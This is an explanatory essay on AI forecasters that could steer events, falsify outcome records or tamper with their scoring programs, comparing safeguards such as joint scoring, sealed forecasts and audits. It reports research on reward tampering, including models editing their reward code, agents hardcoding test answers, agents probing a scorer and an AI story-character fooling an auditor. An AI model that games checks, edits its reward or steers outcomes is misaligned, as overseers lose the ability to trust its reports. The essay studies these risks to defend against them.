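Conditional forecasts are meant to avoid this problem by predicting what will happen under each possible reaction. But a forecaster can still influence which reaction people choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of a hospital deciding which patients get extra care. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A correct forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.09 if the patient goes without, and 0.16 if the patient gets the care. A forecaster scored on the treatment the hospital chooses would therefore prefer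 that the patient go without. It can bring this about by claiming that extra care raises the risk of death to 95%. The hospital then withholds the care, so nobody tests the claim.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the reaction. (A rule that pays the same whatever happens is an exception.)

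*Joint Scoring Rules* solves the hospital's problem by making forecasters compete. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals. If two forecasters both report honestly, their scores are zero whichever treatment the hospital chooses, so neither gains from an easier case. If one makes the false claim about extra care while the other reports the true 20%, the hospital acts on the more hopeful forecast and gives the care. The dishonest forecaster then has an expected loss of about 0.72, compared with its rival's 0.16. The paper proves that with at least two forecasters who know the true probabilities, and a suitable rule for choosing between actions, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the client chooses the action it would prefer if it knew the truth.

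In a simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, models trained without competition became better at predicting the result of the chosen action but worse at predicting the results of the others. The client's results levelled off without competition but kept improving with it. The paper also describes attempts to correct models that had already learned to steer outcomes. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced steering faster and further than removing the forecast's influence from training, which is roughly what training on historical data does.

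Competition stops working if one forecaster knows something its rivals don't. Suppose two analysts are forecasting the cinema appeal, and one secretly telephones donors, which raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8. That analyst reports 0.8 and has an expected loss of 0.16. The other still reports 0.6 and has an expected loss of 0.20, so the calls give the first analyst an advantage of 0.04. Secretly editing the donation records so that 80% of such appeals appear to succeed would give the same advantage. Joint scoring therefore depends on an honest record, although it does give rivals a reason to look for tampering and expose it.

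### Paying for honesty instead of a low loss

Boeken and colleagues' own remedy is to stop rewarding predictability. They score only the part of the Brier loss that comes from misreporting. This requires several outcomes that followed the same forecast. If f is the forecast and r is the share of n events that happened, the estimated penalty is

(r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

where the second term corrects for luck in a small sample. Suppose a newspaper publishes the same forecast for 20 similar cinema appeals. If the analyst says 1.0 and 16 appeals succeed, the penalty is 0.04 − 0.008, or about 0.03. If the analyst says 0.6 and 12 succeed, it is about −0.01. On average the penalties are 0.04 and 0, so exaggeration no longer pays.

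An analyst who knows the chance of success would gain nothing by telephoning donors or editing the records, because an honest report already has an expected penalty of 0. An analyst who doesn't know the chance could still do either to make the results match a guess. The newspaper would estimate r from the records, so it couldn't detect an edit. It also couldn't use this method for a one-time appeal.

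Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an audit. An expert is more likely to be caught and fined the further the forecast is from the true probability before the forecast influences it. One of Chan's models of influence matches the cinema appeal, where the true probability moves halfway from 0.6 towards whatever the analyst publishes. Suppose the chance of getting caught is the square of the gap between the report and 0.6. With a fine of 1, equal to the worst possible Brier loss, the analyst's best report falls from 1.0 to 0.65. With a fine of 10, it falls to 0.605. Chan proves that no fine brings it all the way to 0.6 under any strictly proper scoring rule.

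Paying the expert a fixed salary and keeping the audit does work. The salary doesn't depend on the outcome record, so the expert gains nothing by editing it and can only do better by avoiding the fine. But the auditor has to know the true probability, at least roughly, and a newspaper with such an auditor wouldn't need the analyst. Chan acknowledges this and adds that it is unclear how to fine a piece of software. The audit would also produce its own evidence, which a dishonest expert would have a reason to falsify.

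A last proposal concerns questions with several self-consistent answers, such as the one about the bank, where 0.1 and 0.9 would both be honest forecasts. The oracle gives a range instead of a single number, and a mathematical rule set in advance determines the range, so the oracle can't choose among the answers. Under a mild condition, the range for a probability runs from its value when nobody has any forecast to the self-fulfilling value that people would reach by asking repeatedly. For company 20's profit, it would run from 6 to 10.5. The rule defines the correct answer but doesn't make the oracle give it. Training or testing the oracle would still require scores, and therefore a trustworthy record.

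### The safeguards compared

In the table, "open" means that the safeguard itself does nothing about that route.

| Safeguard | Scoring tampering | Record tampering | Outcome steering | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the future by the current scoring program | Closed | Open | Open | The program affects the world only through the forecaster's actions |
| Filtering training experience | Closed if the estimates are good | Closed only with a true model of the outcome | Open | Initial experience without exploits |
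| Belief-based reward | Open | Closed, but nothing checks the beliefs | Open | Accurate beliefs that the designers can read |
| Several independent measurements | Open | Harder | Open | No shared weak point |
| Counterfactual Oracle | Open | Open | Closed for the answer, open for other actions | A marking system that nothing can manipulate |
| Holtman's blank-screen version | Open | Open | Closed for the answer, open for other actions | A correct model of a situation that never occurs |
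| Sealed forecasts | Open | Closed for the forecast's effect on observers | Closed for the forecast, open for other actions | An honest record and a locked copy |
| Training on resolved questions | Open | Closed for later edits if the copy is locked | Closed during training | Labels that were right to begin with |
| Joint scoring | Open | Open if done secretly | Closed if rivals know as much | An honest record |
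| Conditional forecasts scored only for misreporting | Open | Open to a forecaster who doesn't know the chance | Open to a forecaster who doesn't know the chance | An honest record of repeated events |
| Fixed salary with audits | No score to change, but the audit is a target | No gain from the outcome record, but the audit's evidence is a target | Closed if the expert knows the chance | An auditor who knows the true probability |
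| A range fixed by a rule | Open | Open | Removes the choice between self-consistent answers | An oracle that follows the rule |

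## Whether trained predictors would tamper or steer

All of these safeguards cost something, even if it is only the price of extra gauges, and they are worth the cost only if real predictors might tamper or steer. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent would, but it chooses the best action by definition, whereas engineers make real predictors by adjusting a program's weights. The argument that such a program would come to treat accuracy as a reward it can tamper with has three premises:

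1. Access: its forecasts or other actions can affect the event, the record or the scoring.
2. Training: the training method favours outputs that improve the score through those effects.
3. Ability: it becomes capable of finding such outputs.

For a single system, all three can hold for steering and fail for tampering, or the other way round.

### What a predictor can affect

A forecast can affect an event because people read it. Sempere (2020), in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, describes a 2014 forecast that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 if nobody intervened further. The number proved far too high, and people later credited the forecast with helping to trigger the international response that averted the worst case. Sempere also quotes a newspaper article about the 2016 US presidential election. Days before the vote, FBI director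 James Comey told Congress that he had reopened an investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. He later acknowledged that he had assumed she would win, and that this was a factor in his decision. According to the article, election forecasts encourage such assumptions, though nobody can say how much they influenced Comey.

A program that only outputs a number has much less access to the record and the scoring than an agent that can run commands and send emails. A program that writes paragraphs for people to read falls between the two.

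Access also depends on whether the event has already happened. Suppose engineers let an agent practise on questions about last year's elections. It can't steer, because it can't change who won. But if the engineers keep the answers on the computer where the agent runs its code, the agent might edit the answers or the marking program. It might also read the answers, which is cheating but leaves the record intact. When the engineers later release the agent and ask it about next month's elections, there is no answer file to edit yet, but the agent may be able to influence voters. The same agent could therefore have opportunities to tamper during training but to steer only after release.

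### One question and three kinds of training

The cinema appeal, whose chance of success is 0.3 + 0.5p after a published forecast of p, shows how much the training method matters.

Engineers could train a program on a file of old appeals. If another analyst had published a forecast of 0.5 for each appeal, 55% would have succeeded, and the program would learn to report 0.55. As with the rain station's old logs, the outcomes would already be settled, so training couldn't favour a report for influencing them.

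Engineers could instead publish the program's forecasts and update it after each result. The standard method is *gradient descent*, which moves each weight in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The calculation treats the result y as fixed, so it ignores any effect of the forecast p on y. The loss (p − y)² has a slope of 2(p − y), so each success raises the forecast and each failure lowers it. These changes balance on average when the forecast equals the real chance, which happens at 0.6. The program settles there, even though a forecast of 1.0 would score better.

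With reinforcement learning, the program tries various reports, receives each one's actual score as a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. Donors have already reacted by the time the score arrives, so the reward reflects the report's influence on them. The expected loss is 0.3 − 0.1p, so the program will drift towards reporting 1.0.

| Training method | Report it settles on | Real chance after publication | Expected loss |
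|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting old appeals | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.245 |
| Gradient descent on the results of published forecasts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Reinforcement by the score | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The same comparison applies if the forecast changes the record instead of the event. For example, an observer who has read "90% chance of rain" might log a doubtful drizzle as rain. Only reinforcement would favour exaggerating the forecast to influence the observer.

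Gradient descent and reinforcement learning differ even more in how they respond to scoring tampering. Gradient descent calculates the gradient from the loss formula, so training doesn't favor an answer that makes the scoring program malfunction. Reinforcement learning uses whatever score the program returns, so if the agent happens to try an answer that triggers a perfect score, training will make it more likely to give that answer again.

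Trial and error would also find some of these opportunities much faster than others. At the cinema, a report of 1.0 scores 0.04 better on average than a report of 0.6, but individual results vary so much that the learner would need about 420 appeals with each report before the difference reached twice its standard error. If the forecast had less influence, with a slope of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the best report would be about 0.63, and telling it apart from 0.6 would take roughly 240,000 appeals with each. An agent that rewrites the scoring program gets a loss of 0 on its first attempt, lower than an honest report of 0.6 can ever get.

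If an agent can both tamper with the scoring and nudge donors, it will probably learn to tamper through blind reinforcement long before it learns to nudge donors. That delay no longer protects against steering if the agent already understands donors well enough to work out how they would respond to a confident forecast.

### Hidden incentives in small experiments

Krueger and colleagues tested the training premise for steering in 2020. They call an incentive *hidden* if a learner behaves as though it weren't there, and *revealed* if the learner would act on it given enough training and capacity. They asked whether changing only the training method could reveal an incentive.

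In their prediction test, a program predicts two numbers each round. Both average zero, so the intended prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. If each number has a variance of 1, an honest program has an expected total squared error of 2 per round. A program that always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to its expected error on that number and removes 1 from its error on the other, for a total of about 1.25. This is steering, because the second number actually becomes easier to predict.

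Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never made this sacrifice. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many programs in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Large populations often failed the test. Each program still learned by gradient descent from the same loss, but selection between programs now favoured those that had made their own later rounds easier.

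A second test used an agent that plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more now but loses a full point in the next round. The researchers set the agent to care only about its present reward, so it should always defect. Population-based training again produced agents that often cooperated. Q-learning, a standard method that was used without a population, produced an agent that cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. This agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly experienced cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. Its average rewards therefore made cooperation look about as good as defection. The result depended on starting conditions that the researchers chose, and without those conditions the agent always learned to defect. Still, it shows that an agent can act on an incentive that its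 designers thought they had removed.

They also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves the programs between copies of the environment so that each program's investment benefits a different program. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten agents and selection at every step.

Their third experiment used the simulated content recommender. Twenty programs learned to predict which article a user would click, with or without selection every ten steps. Over 20 trials, selection made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. When the researchers compared programs of equal accuracy, selection caused more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it. This fits the ability premise, since only fairly good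 predictors seem to have exploited the incentive. Context swapping did not help in this experiment.

The simulated users change by design, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how much real recommenders change their users. It does support the claim that engineers who add competition between copies can turn a harmless predictor into one that steers, even if they don't change what they score.

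### Predict-O-Matic and its replies

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) imagines a forecasting system built to be accurate that ends up interfering with the world. Sempere quotes several of its warnings. People will vote and trade on the system's answers, so those answers will shape events. A horrible but unchanging future would minimise prediction error because it would be easy to predict. Anyone who can cause surprising events has a reason to bet on them first.

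Another passage describes a large group of connections inside the system that "thinks strategically". The group makes some predictions slightly worse for its own purposes, but the learning algorithm keeps it because it also produces useful information. Since the group uses the forecasts to pursue something other than the score, removing the reward for steering might not stop it.

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that a predictor need not model its own influence. A learning algorithm that finds its own past outputs in its data will look for patterns in them as it would in any other data. It may learn that a certain metal box tends to make accurate predictions and still treat the box like any other object. Maxwell also argued that the predictor can't know what it will predict while it is still working that out.

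One commenter, evhub, objected that training tends to favour simple models. If a predictor needs a model of itself, keeping that model separate from the machinery it predicts with would store the same information twice, so a simpler predictor would use the same machinery for both. Maxwell replied that training data is rarely about the program being trained, and compared the objection to expecting a compression program to be unusually good at compressing its own source code. Neither had an experiment that settled the question.

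Lukas Finnveden argued that if the predictor's forecasts affect the data that engineers evaluate it on, training will favour a model that can find self-fulfilling forecasts, because its forecasts come true. He agreed that this probably wouldn't happen if engineers trained the model only on data it couldn't affect and then froze it.

Demski's own response was that a predictor can reach self-fulfilling forecasts without looking for them. Suppose someone often asks the system what they will do, and then tends to do what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the system learns the new pattern, and its next forecasts make their behaviour more regular still.

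Vanessa Kosoy gave a simple mathematical version in the same discussion. In each round, a predictor names outcome A or outcome B, choosing at random according to its current probabilities. A happens 99% of the time when the predictor names it, and B happens every time the predictor names it. The predictor assumes that each outcome has a fixed chance regardless of which one it names. If it starts by giving A a probability of 0.5, A will happen in 49.5% of rounds, so it lowers its estimate a little and names A less often. If it refits its estimate after each long batch of rounds, using only that batch, the probability of A will be about 0.18 after 100 batches and will keep falling. In the end, it names B every time and is always right.

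This predictor doesn't model its own influence or try to make anything predictable, but it still ends up with the more reliable of the two self-fulfilling forecasts. Something similar could happen with the failing bank, where the self-consistent forecasts were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A program updated by gradient descent would drift up to 0.9 if its early forecasts were a little above 0.6, and down to 0.1 if they were a little below.

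Maxwell accepted much of this in a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. He pointed out that two predictors with no self-knowledge could together move towards a self-fulfilling forecast if each kept learning what the other had predicted.

A lack of self-knowledge therefore does not prevent influence, though it makes a predictor less likely to choose deliberately between self-fulfilling forecasts. It protects better against tampering. Forecasts can drift into agreement with a biased observer, but a program will come to open a database and change "no" to "yes" only if it tries that action by chance and is rewarded, or understands what the action would do.

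### Being trained on a score and wanting it

Even if training rewards tampering, the trained system might not care about the reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that people wrongly assume a system trained by reward will pursue reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. He claims that reinforcement learning won't usually produce agents that mainly want reward.

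He argues that training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action. When an agent puts rubbish in a bin and somebody presses the reward button, this includes recognising rubbish and moving towards it. Training can strengthen thoughts about the button only if the agent was already having them. An agent that later learns how the button works may even have a reason to leave it alone, because pressing it would train the agent to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish.

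One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for passing on genes but didn't produce people whose main aim is to pass on their genes. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. An agent rewarded only when it reaches a red object may learn to seek red objects.

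Turner adds that a similar lesson applies to the loss signals used to train predictors. Applied to forecasting, his point is that a low training loss can't show which of several aims a program has learned. The aims would lead to different behaviour once the rain forecaster could do more than report a number:

| What the predictor has learned to pursue | Would it seed the clouds? | Would it edit the database? | Would it rewrite the scorer? |
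|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting what the evidence supports | No | No | No |
| Having its forecasts come true | Yes | No | No |
| Matching the database | Yes | Yes | No |
| Getting a low published loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the predictor in the last row resembles Turner's reward optimizer. If he is right that such systems are unlikely, there is less reason to worry about scoring tampering. That is less reassuring about steering, because a predictor that aims to make its forecasts come true will steer even if it doesn't aim for a high score. Many programs may also have no aim that would persist outside their training conditions, and none of the rows would describe those programs well.

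Turner later added a note restricting his argument to methods that strengthen well-rewarded actions without using a model of their consequences. The argument therefore does not cover an agent that plans by predicting its future reward, like Ring and Orseau's, which pursues reward by design. Critics add that a simple training method might itself produce a program that plans this way. Language models are also trained on text about rewards before their reinforcement training begins, so reinforcement can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. Turner wrote in the original essay that he had not yet analysed this case.

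He also accepts that an agent that hits the button while exploring would become more likely to hit it again, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands what the button does. A forecaster could therefore tamper without wanting a good score. If it once edited the answer file by accident and scored well, it could develop a habit of editing answer files.

### Predicting false records

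A predictor trained on a falsified record might learn both to predict the false entries and to recognise signs of tampering. Knowledge of those signs would be useful to an auditor and potentially to the predictor. In 2023, Roger and colleagues tested whether an auditor could extract this knowledge.

The researchers trained language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters to predict the measurements in their four datasets, including misleading ones. One dataset was about the vault with the diamond. Another consisted of stories about an AI with a profit target, which either earned the money or tried to fool an auditor who checked the bank's website, telephoned the bank and analysed the transactions. The researchers rated the predictions by how often a case with a positive measurement got a higher score than a case with a negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models'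 ratings were 0.97 for the vault and 0.92 for the stories.

It was harder to separate real positives from fake ones when all the measurements looked good. The researchers had some simple cases that they knew were free of tampering, and a larger set that might include it. In one method, they searched inside the model for whatever distinguished cases with conflicting measurements, on the assumption that successful tampering would leave similar traces to failed tampering. This worked better than any other method on the stories but was far from perfect. Some simpler methods tended to rate the fake positives above the real ones.

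Several methods beat the simple alternatives on the vault. None helped much on a dataset of short computer functions, where the measurements were also hard for the models to predict. One fake function in that dataset is supposed to add two numbers but doubles the first, and it passes because the tests only try 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The tests are weak but their results aren't falsified, so this dataset is closer to gaming than to record tampering.

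The researchers constructed the misleading cases, so the results are only indirect evidence about the ability premise. They suggest that predictors of this size can learn how a corrupted record behaves, and that an auditor can recover only part of that knowledge.

### Evidence from recent language models

The closest evidence from newer systems comes from programming. By 2025, language models trained with reinforcement learning often passed tests by writing the expected answers into their code instead of solving the problem. This is also gaming rather than tampering, because the tests themselves are unchanged.

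Direct editing of the reward looks rarer. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic trained language models on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, then gave them access to the code that computed their reward. The models changed that code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This partly supports Turner, but the experiment had not previously rewarded the models for this particular act. If engineers left the same access open throughout training, a few successes might be enough to make such edits common. The language models that Africa and Ting allowed to grade themselves could more easily just award a high grade, and training taught them to do so.

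METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in one evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how its scorer worked. Like the programming models and the models in Anthropic's experiment, these agents were carrying out tasks rather than forecasting. The evidence applies best to a forecasting agent that trains on resolved questions and can access the program that scores it, because it could raise its score by tampering, much as a programming agent with access to its tests could. The evidence tells us little about steering, since passing a programming test doesn't involve making a forecast come true.

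### What nobody has shown

Apparently no one has publicly shown that a deployed AI forecaster steered an event, or tampered with a record or a scoring program, to improve its score. The Ebola forecast influenced events, but the influence made it less accurate, and nothing suggests that the forecasters wanted a better score. Krueger and colleagues observed steering to improve a score, but only in small simulations.

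The evidence about people is stronger. Sempere describes Replication Markets, a project in which people predict whether scientific findings will hold up when other researchers repeat the studies. Repeating a study takes a long time, so the project paid some prizes early, using an estimate computed from the participants' own surveys. Its organisers reported a coordinated "attack" that accounted for about a third of the surveys in one round. Sempere speculates that the participants behind it were trying to exploit the payment rule. If so, they were tampering with the record used in place of real replication results.

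The lack of a public case involving AI is only weak evidence that AI forecasters don't tamper or steer, since both can be hard to detect. But there may be few cases to find, because forecasters trained entirely on fixed data have had no chance to learn either behaviour by influencing records or outcomes.

To test for steering directly, researchers could train two groups of identical forecasting agents by reinforcement on events in a simulated town, publishing one group's forecasts and sealing the other's until the events were over. Overconfidence would affect both groups, so extra exaggeration in the published group would suggest steering. If the forecasts had as much influence as the cinema forecast has, a few hundred events per report would be enough to detect the advantage of steering. To test for tampering, the researchers could give both groups write access to the outcome record, keep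 a second copy out of reach, and count how often the two copies differed as training went on.
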